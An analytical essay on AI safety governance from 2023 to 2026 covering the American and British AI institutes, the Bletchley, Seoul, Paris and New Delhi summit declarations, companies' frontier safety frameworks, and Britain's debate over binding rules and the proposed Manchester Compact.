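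Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission was the same. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and speed.

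CAISI's daily work was similar to its predecessor's, but Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's order had also made developers report tests of whether a model could manipulate events or copy itself, and Lutnick mentioned neither. Such risks are hard to demonstrate before they cause harm. CAISI was also to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems and to resist foreign regulation of American technology, which is closer to trade policy than to safety testing.

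The centre then declined. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was filling in as of November. The centre had stopped publishing its findings on models, which Congress began asking about in August, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or soften the findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. The centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

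### No statute for the institute

Congress could have prevented some of this. A statute can fix an office's name and duties, require it to publish its findings, and authorise its budget. A commerce secretary cannot change these provisions with a press release. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and a law cannot ensure that an administration chooses a good director.

In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the institute in law, but neither bill passed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026, after the change of government, a House Science panel advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee and none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's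 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said the bills might be combined for a vote in December.

For three years the institute had supporters in both parties, but Congress passed no law authorizing it. Committees kept approving the idea, so opposition to it does not explain this very well. A more likely reason is that a small testing office is rarely anyone's top priority, while the large bills it could be attached to contain provisions that people fight over.

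### How long executive orders last

About three quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked. This makes the revocation of Biden's order seem more unusual than it was, because the figure includes many orders that nobody had a reason to revoke. An order that sets up a commission, for example, can remain in effect for decades after the commission has finished its work.

The best-known study of the question is Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), published in the *American Journal of Political Science*. Thrower, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, applied survival analysis to data on revocations from 1937 to 2013. Medical researchers use this method to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Here it estimates what raises or lowers an order's risk of being revoked while it stands. It can also handle orders that are still in force, whose eventual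 lifespans are not yet known.

Thrower argues that an order's lifespan depends partly on features fixed when the president signs it and partly on later political conditions. Her results support this. In particular, an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who issued it.

In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 old orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations that Thrower recorded. The White House called them "obsolete or inactive", so most of them provide little evidence about ideology. When Thrower leaves them out, her main effects get weaker. I would treat the finding about ideology as a general tendency and not rely on its exact size.

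Biden's order fits the tendency well. The other party took power after campaigning against the order, and Trump returned to office with a plan to undo his predecessor's work quickly. He revoked 78 orders and memoranda on one day in 2025. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's on taking office in 2017. The comparison isn't exact because the 2025 figure includes memoranda, but the increase is large. A base rate from 1937 to 2013 probably understates the current risk of revocation when the White House changes parties.

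The study also measures only when a president revokes an order, not when the policy stops operating. Thrower notes in a later post on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, that her article concentrates on constraints outside the executive branch. How officials put an order together inside the government may also affect how long it lasts. That seems important here, because placing the institute in NIST, under the Commerce Department's own authority, protected it from the revocation.

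*Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to suggest why some of a president's policies might survive an unfriendly successor. A sympathetic president's action can strengthen a previously weak interest group, which then softens opposition to the policy. The institute had supporters of this kind. OpenAI, which had signed a testing agreement with it, was by 2026 asking policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. The reporting duty mainly produced paperwork for a handful of companies and confidential files for officials, and probably no organised group stood to lose much when the duty ended.

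### Whether a law would have done better

The argument that the order failed because it was not law rests mostly on the reporting duty, the only part of the order's safety section that required American AI developers to do anything. Trump ended that duty in a day. If it had been in a statute, he would have needed Congress to repeal it. Even a final regulation would have slowed him down, but Commerce did not propose one until September 2024, with comments due on 11 October, which left about three months to finish it before Trump took office.

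However, Congress was not offering Biden a statute, so the realistic alternative to the order was to have no reporting duty at all, or to rely on the voluntary commitments that companies had already made. The order also left behind an office that tests models, agreements with two leading developers, technical guidance and rules for the government's own use of AI, which supporters can fairly call a lot for a revoked order.

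I find the first argument more convincing about companies and the second more convincing about the government. The work that lasted was either done by agencies themselves or agreed to by companies. It was also cheap, and a new administration could use it for its own purposes. But survival can mean very little. The office has no permanent director and no longer publishes its results, which is far from what Biden's officials intended, and the lack of a statute made it easier to leave the office in that state.

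The Congressional Research Service found that parts of the order Trump signed in June 2026 resemble Biden's, although the newer order asks companies to take part voluntarily and concentrates on cybersecurity. Commerce also still has the power Biden used to require companies to answer surveys. That power comes from the Defense Production Act and an order Obama signed in 2012, and Trump's revocation did not change either one. As long as the act remains in force, the department could probably send developers its January 2024 survey again without a new executive order.

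## Declarations between governments, from Bletchley to New Delhi

On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order, the leaders of the G7 countries issued a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each ended with a text. Governments used these documents to promise to cooperate, meet again and encourage companies to behave well. By New Delhi, they had stopped writing about dangerous models.

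### The G7 code of conduct

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the EU also takes part. Japan started the group's talks on AI at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, so they became known as the Hiroshima Process. In their October statement, the leaders welcomed a voluntary code of 11 actions and called on developers to commit to it.

The G7 countries took a more useful step in February 2025 by launching a reporting scheme. Participating companies answer a questionnaire on seven subjects, including risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full. Anyone can then compare two developers' answers to the same question, which was not possible with the White House promises.

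The questionnaire is voluntary. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had filed nothing. The other three are from China, which is not in the G7.

### Bletchley

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were among the signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and "unintended issues of control", meaning models that do not do what people want.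 Getting the United States and China to agree on this description of the risks was probably the summit's main achievement.

The Bletchley Declaration's commitments were much weaker than its description of AI's risks. Governments agreed that developers of frontier models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. Each country would build its own policies, which might differ. The signatories resolved to support a scientific research network but set no budget or date for it. Their only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, and they kept it.

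A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China was not included. Governments planned to work with developers to test new models, and Britain had just founded an institute to do it. Four major developers agreed to let the institute test their models before release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). When the magazine asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department answered that the newer agreements from Seoul "speak for themselves".

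OpenAI later described itself as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, but the declaration lists only governments and the EU. OpenAI took part in the summit's testing session. The mistake is easy to make because the summit produced several documents, but the difference matters because governments made no promise in the declaration on any company's behalf.

### Seoul

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders, ministers and companies each agreed to a separate text there.

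The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, had the same backers as the Bletchley testing session: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", so safety was already one goal among three. They supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and in an annex they declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for the science of AI safety.

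Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement the next day. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign it, while Mexico and New Zealand did. The statement describes danger more exactly than any other in the series, and it identifies two kinds of ability that could make a model a severe risk. The first is helping people outside governments to make or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

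They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which the risk from a model would be severe without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and in practice each company has set its own.

### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments also announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the one at the White House and included France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute) and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and China's 01.AI and MiniMax signed later.

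Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles severe risks, by the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out how a framework should work:

1. The company sets thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and gives examples.
2. It assesses its models before release, and during training where appropriate, to see how close they are to a threshold.
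3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold.
4. If no safeguard can do that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

OpenAI's framework is a good example. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, describes the framework's thresholds for biology. A model is "High" if it gives someone with only basic training real help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI then needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if it could let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

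Companies set the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. It defines that approach as everything in the eight numbered paragraphs, which, read literally, includes even the promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous.

### How many companies kept the promise

Around the Paris deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, included 11 of the 20 companies, counting xAI's draft. Nvidia published later in 2025, which raised the total to 12. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had written a framework for AI on its devices, but METR did not count either. Six companies had produced nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute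 found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026.

This record is better than it looks. All the leading American developers published something. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks when the summit opened, and the other nine were published afterwards, several within days of the deadline. That is fairly good evidence that the promise changed what companies did, and there is no comparable evidence for the White House commitments. The promise was easier to keep because METR had suggested the idea in 2023 and companies could copy existing documents, and because a company whose models are far from dangerous gives up little by promising not to release dangerous ones.

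In METR's comparison, nine of the 12 frameworks had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul text requires both, but only six had them: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's had neither. By this measure, six of the 20 signatories had put the hardest part of the promise in writing by December 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same 12 documents on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper acknowledges that young industries will naturally do badly against nuclear power. But it also found that a company that copied its competitors' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

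No company in the paper scored as much as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The Seoul text ends by requiring that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but this isn't possible for many of the companies' thresholds because they depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined Anthropic in weakening or withdrawing pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a red line. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors were doing. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, but its clause on evolving approaches gives the companies a defence if they have explained their reasons. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found revisions in 2025 that weakened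 commitments without clear justification.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled experimental and without a safety report. It published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a longer report in late June. On 29 August a group of British politicians published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, put the number of signatories at 60. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, from the British Parliament and the legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter, and its volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign.

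The letter relied on the last paragraph of the Seoul commitments, under which companies explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models. Google had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's institute for testing. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that the company would not tell reporters whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

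Five months after the release, Google answered part of the question. In its reply to the letter, it said that it was keeping its commitments, that its models go through safety checks by the British institute and other outside testers, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

Read literally, the Seoul text gives Google a reasonable case. It sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, does not define "deploy", and lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information. But people had been using the model for three months when the full report appeared, which defeats much of the purpose of a safety report. It is also hard to see what commercial secret Google would have revealed by confirming that a government institute had tested the model. The politicians wanted Google to count any publicly available model as deployed, commit to a timetable for its reports, and name the testers and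 the dates of their tests. Each request would fill a gap in the Seoul text, so its drafters share some of the blame.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model", Nolan reported. The Seoul commitments apply only to frontier models, and each company decides which of its models qualify. They also name no one to rule on complaints, so the dispute over Gemini ended with a letter and a press statement.

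### Paris

France and India chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China, India and all 27 EU members signed its closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Counts of the signatories vary. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported 58 countries, while The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 61 for Paris. One published list has 57 countries, not counting a duplicate entry for Estonia, plus international bodies, research institutes, non-profits and the AI company Hugging Face.

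The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance, representing the new Trump administration in Paris, warned other governments against excessive regulation and argued that they were already too worried about AI's dangers.

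Britain's criticism of the text had some merit. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but their main priorities were wider access, jobs, energy use and avoiding concentrated markets. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they undertook to keep addressing was to "information integrity", which mostly means disinformation. Companies were due to deliver safety frameworks at this summit, but the statement does not mention which of them had done so. Its concrete projects were a platform for public-interest AI, observatories on jobs, and work on energy use with the International Energy Agency.

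Leaders decide little at such meetings. EU governments, for example, approved the statement by written vote on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records the vote and classes the text as a non-binding instrument ("NBI").

### New Delhi

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The declaration came out late on Saturday, a day later than expected, and both the United States and China endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Britain and Russia also endorsed it. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Other totals range from 88 in early reports to 91 countries and organisations in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, probably because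 more countries joined later.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". The closest it comes is a section on "secure and trusted AI", where the signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policy frameworks, and mention a new voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks. Elsewhere they "take note" of six initiatives or sets of guidance, on subjects from reskilling to energy. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Companies also made pledges in New Delhi, but these were about data on how people use AI, not safety frameworks.

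India wanted this change of subject. The Week describes the earlier summits as concentrating on frontier risks and voluntary commitments, and India as broadening the agenda to include economic growth and social inclusion. Most of the countries on the list have no company that builds frontier models. Being shut out of AI is a more immediate worry for them than a laboratory losing control of it, and a summit only about frontier risk would have offered them little.

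Governments are also more willing to sign a text that asks less of them. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, nearly 60 in Paris and almost 90 in New Delhi, while the passages on dangerous models shrank from several paragraphs to none. The United States signed again when the text respected "national sovereignty" and left security measures to industry. This doesn't show whether the Trump administration would have signed a text with a paragraph on severe risks.

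### Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons

Leaders' most specific statement about AI in these years came outside the summit series, when Joe Biden and China's Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner". According to a news agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point about nuclear weapons.

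Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The United States had already adopted the principle in its 2022 nuclear policy review, so the new part was China's agreement.

The sentence covers only the final decision. AI could still run the sensors that warn of an attack, choose targets or recommend a launch to an officer with ten minutes to decide, and a person would formally remain in control. The presidents did not define human control or agree on a way to verify it. Russia and the other nuclear-armed states were not involved. There was no joint document, and each government summarized the conversation separately.

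Neither side gave up much, since it is hard to imagine a president who wants a machine to decide on nuclear war. The promise is more credible than most because the two governments were almost certainly keeping it already. Such a statement is useful mostly as agreed wording from which officials can start negotiating harder questions, such as warning systems.

Biden left office nine weeks later, and a summary of a meeting does not bind a successor. Trump and Xi would have to repeat the words to make them a common position of the present governments. The principle has a firmer basis in the defence law that Congress passed in December 2024, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

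### Trade and supply chains

The United States has also been collecting signatures for a different kind of AI text, about supply chains. The best known is the *Pax Silica Declaration*, which the State Department launched in December 2025 and more countries joined in 2026. Its signatories want secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI models, with fewer "excessive dependencies", a phrase presumably aimed at China. The American official in charge was Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, several ranks below the president.

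The declaration does not mention AI safety. The phrase "frontier foundation models" appears once, in a list of the parts of the technology supply chain. The signatories call for "trusted" developers and "trustworthy" systems, but trust here depends mainly on the supplier's country, so a model could count as trusted without anyone having tested it.

The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, is similar. It identifies its backers only as "the undersigned" and mentions no head of government. The backers favour "pro-innovation regulation", want builders and start-ups to be able to "test, deploy, and scale" AI, and plan to cooperate on energy, chips and exports. A third text, the US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact*, is a form with a blank for the signing organisation's name. Signatories support the G20's objectives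 on AI and prosperity and voluntarily pledge to invest in training workers. The compact contains nothing about testing models.

Trump signed the 2026 accord with American companies in the same year, so the lack of safety language does not prove that the administration had no interest in safety. But governments that joined these partnerships got no say over how those companies test their models. Britain hopes to bring AI safety back to the G20 in 2027 with its proposed Manchester Compact.

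### What lasted

The language on dangerous models was the first thing to go. This table compares the texts that governments endorsed at the four summits.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Severe or catastrophic harm | Yes | Yes, in the ministers' text | No | No |
| Loss of human control over AI | Yes | Yes, in the ministers' text | No | No |
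| AI safety institutes | Not by name | Yes | No | No |
| What developers should do | Take a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety | The same, with a reference to the companies' commitments | Only a note of earlier voluntary commitments | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Next meeting | In 2024 | In France | A list of other events | None named |

Four summits took place in 27 months, and the series continued through changes of government in Britain and the United States. But only the Bletchley summit had "safety" in its title, and a series that continues with other subjects does not serve the purpose its founders set.

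The scientific work has done better. Governments at Bletchley wanted a shared understanding of the evidence on AI risks, and a panel of experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio began writing a report on it. Ministers at Seoul had an interim version. The final version, the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The report may have survived because it needs some money and a secretariat but does not require any government to change its policies.

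The network of institutes, which the leaders at Seoul had called an "ambition", first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The members are technical offices that want to compare testing methods, and they can continue to do so under almost any name as long as their governments fund them.

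The most durable result came from the companies' promises at Seoul, because legislators took up the idea of a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes the rules in California and the EU. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own, although it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. In the EU, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code but has not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

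## Britain from Sunak to Burnham

Britain held the first AI safety summit and co-hosted the second, but unlike California and the EU it has no law on frontier models. Its prime ministers can't blame the legislature, because Rishi Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have each had a majority in the House of Commons. Sunak, a Conservative, thought binding rules would probably be necessary eventually. Starmer's Labour Party promised them before the 2024 election. Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer in July 2026 and wants an international agreement before any British bill.

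### An institute without a statute

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. He wanted the institute to find out what the best models could do before the government wrote rules for them. The institute took over the work of a government taskforce with £100 million to spend.

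Ministers set up the institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without a vote in Parliament, as they can with any team of civil servants, and they can rename or close it the same way. It therefore has no legal power to demand a model, inspect a developer's records or delay a release. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

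The British institute grew, while the American one, whose legal basis was equally weak, declined. The British institute had about 30 technical staff in the spring of 2024 and more than 100 a year or so later. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American institute's, based on figures in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The latest Budget added £500 million for projects including frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government's announcement did not give the institute's share.

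The most likely reason for the difference is that no large British party campaigned against the institute. Labour kept it after winning power, and Burnham has publicly credited Sunak with founding it. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise Sunak on AI. An office not established by statute depends on this kind of goodwill, which has been enough in Britain so far.

Goodwill has been a less reliable way to get access to models. The four developers that promised access at Bletchley were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection, according to Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. In 2024 the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models to test before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

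Access has improved since then, but it still depends on the companies. In November 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation had made the institute's "invaluable work" possible. But that cooperation guaranteed neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents, and it did not settle what happens when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If the institute found that a new model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer thought its safeguards were good enough, the institute could argue with the company and warn ministers, but nobody in the government would have a power designed to stop the release.

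MPs have also had trouble reaching the institute. The same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), asked in July 2026 to meet its staff and waited almost two months for confirmation.

### Labour's promise of binding rules

Sunak wanted to legislate only after the government had evidence from testing. At the end of the Bletchley summit he told reporters that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", according to Heren's *AI should be seen as a 'co-pilot'*. He also said that legislation takes time and that a government has to know exactly what it is legislating for.

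Labour's 2024 manifesto went further and promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, included an intention to legislate but no bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Such a bill would have dealt with most of the access problem.

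Ministers' answers to parliamentary questions then changed. In March 2025, when an MP asked about giving the institute regulatory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In July she answered a similar question by saying that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A minister in the House of Lords used the same phrase in October.

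Regulating AI at the point of use means, for example, that the medical regulator checks a hospital's diagnostic tool and the financial regulator checks a bank's credit model. The ministers' approach is sensible for most AI, but Labour's manifesto promise was about the handful of companies whose models can cause harm before any regulated business uses them, such as when a thief steals the weights or the developer loses control during testing. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) warned that even developers do not know how to control AIs that are smarter than they are.

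British newspapers reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the promised bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a wider bill that also covered copyright. A peer told the Lords in June 2026 that Britain feared harming growth and pointed to Europe as a warning, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

None of these reasons is that a bill would fail in Parliament. Staying in step with Washington is probably the most serious reason, since the main developers are American, but it also lets a foreign government decide when Britain can keep a promise to its voters.

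The delay was also bad for business. In a January 2026 parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief, a speaker complained that the government had "stalled" on rules it was supposed to introduce in that session. Companies had to prepare for heavy regulation without knowing whether it would come. That May, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed three ways the government was making AI development responsible: building up the institute, developing an industry that checks AI systems, and regulating at the point of use. He did not mention a bill. At London Tech Week in June, Starmer described a "third path" between ignoring AI and removing its guardrails (*Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026*, 2026). He left office a few weeks later without having introduced an AI bill.

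### Two committees ask for a law

Burnham quickly came under pressure over AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, then wrote to Burnham and the heads of the UN and the OECD to ask for a new treaty, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 22 September, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control and for mandatory safety measures before release. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government wanted to lead the world on AI safety but could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

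In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers from several parties, called for a British AI law. It noted that existing laws apply to AI mostly when someone deploys it, so responsibility falls on the user rather than the designer. No regulator can test a system before release or block it. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for heavier duties on riskier systems and a single AI regulator with the power to enforce them. The committee also wanted to ban some uses outright, such as subliminal manipulation, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. These proposals are close to the EU's approach and much wider than Labour's promise, which covered only a few developers.

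The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators. That was more or less the position the committee had criticised.

The business committee's proposal is closer to the manifesto. In October the committee heard evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then questioned current staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about it. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, they use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them. The committee asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session and for a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks on safety claims, pause high-risk training and delay or ban a release. The institute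 would remain a technical adviser, so its researchers would not have to police companies whose cooperation they need. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his own plan on 30 November 2026, twelve days after the business committee published its report, while answering questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. His office published a summary the same afternoon. He told MPs that he had received a letter from the institute the day before and quoted its conclusion that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute's directors said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

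The letter was mainly about companies using AI to build their next models. If this progressed until AI could build better AI with no human involvement, researchers would call it recursive self-improvement. The directors also told Burnham there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

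Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China, India and the EU, to agree a Manchester Compact on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for the compact. The last column of this table shows what Britain itself requires, based on the gaps the business committee identified.

| Guardrail | What Burnham proposes | What British law requires of frontier developers now |
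|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | No specific duty, including during training and testing |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | No general duty to report AI incidents |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Nothing; the institute tests models by agreement |
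| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it | No special safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse |

The compact is therefore more ambitious than British law, but it leaves difficult questions open. Nobody has a reliable method for making a model do what people want, so a rule requiring control would in practice have to focus on detecting trouble and stopping it. Burnham told the committee that the experts carrying out independent checks might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would give outsiders much deeper access than they have now. His office's summary omits this detail.

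The fourth guardrail may divide governments most. Burnham said that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Putting this into practice would limit open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies release many of the best ones, and France's Mistral also publishes weights. The business committee warned that developers can't easily control such models after release.

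Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at a meeting in Miami in December 2026. Before then, the institute is due to publish proposals for international standards. The leaders' summit in Manchester is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. He offered other countries the institute's expertise in the meantime.

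He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. Such a committee needs no legislation and can settle disputes between departments, such as one that wants investment from AI companies and one that worries about cyberattacks. Its decisions bind the whole government. However, its discussions are private, and the next prime minister could abolish it immediately.

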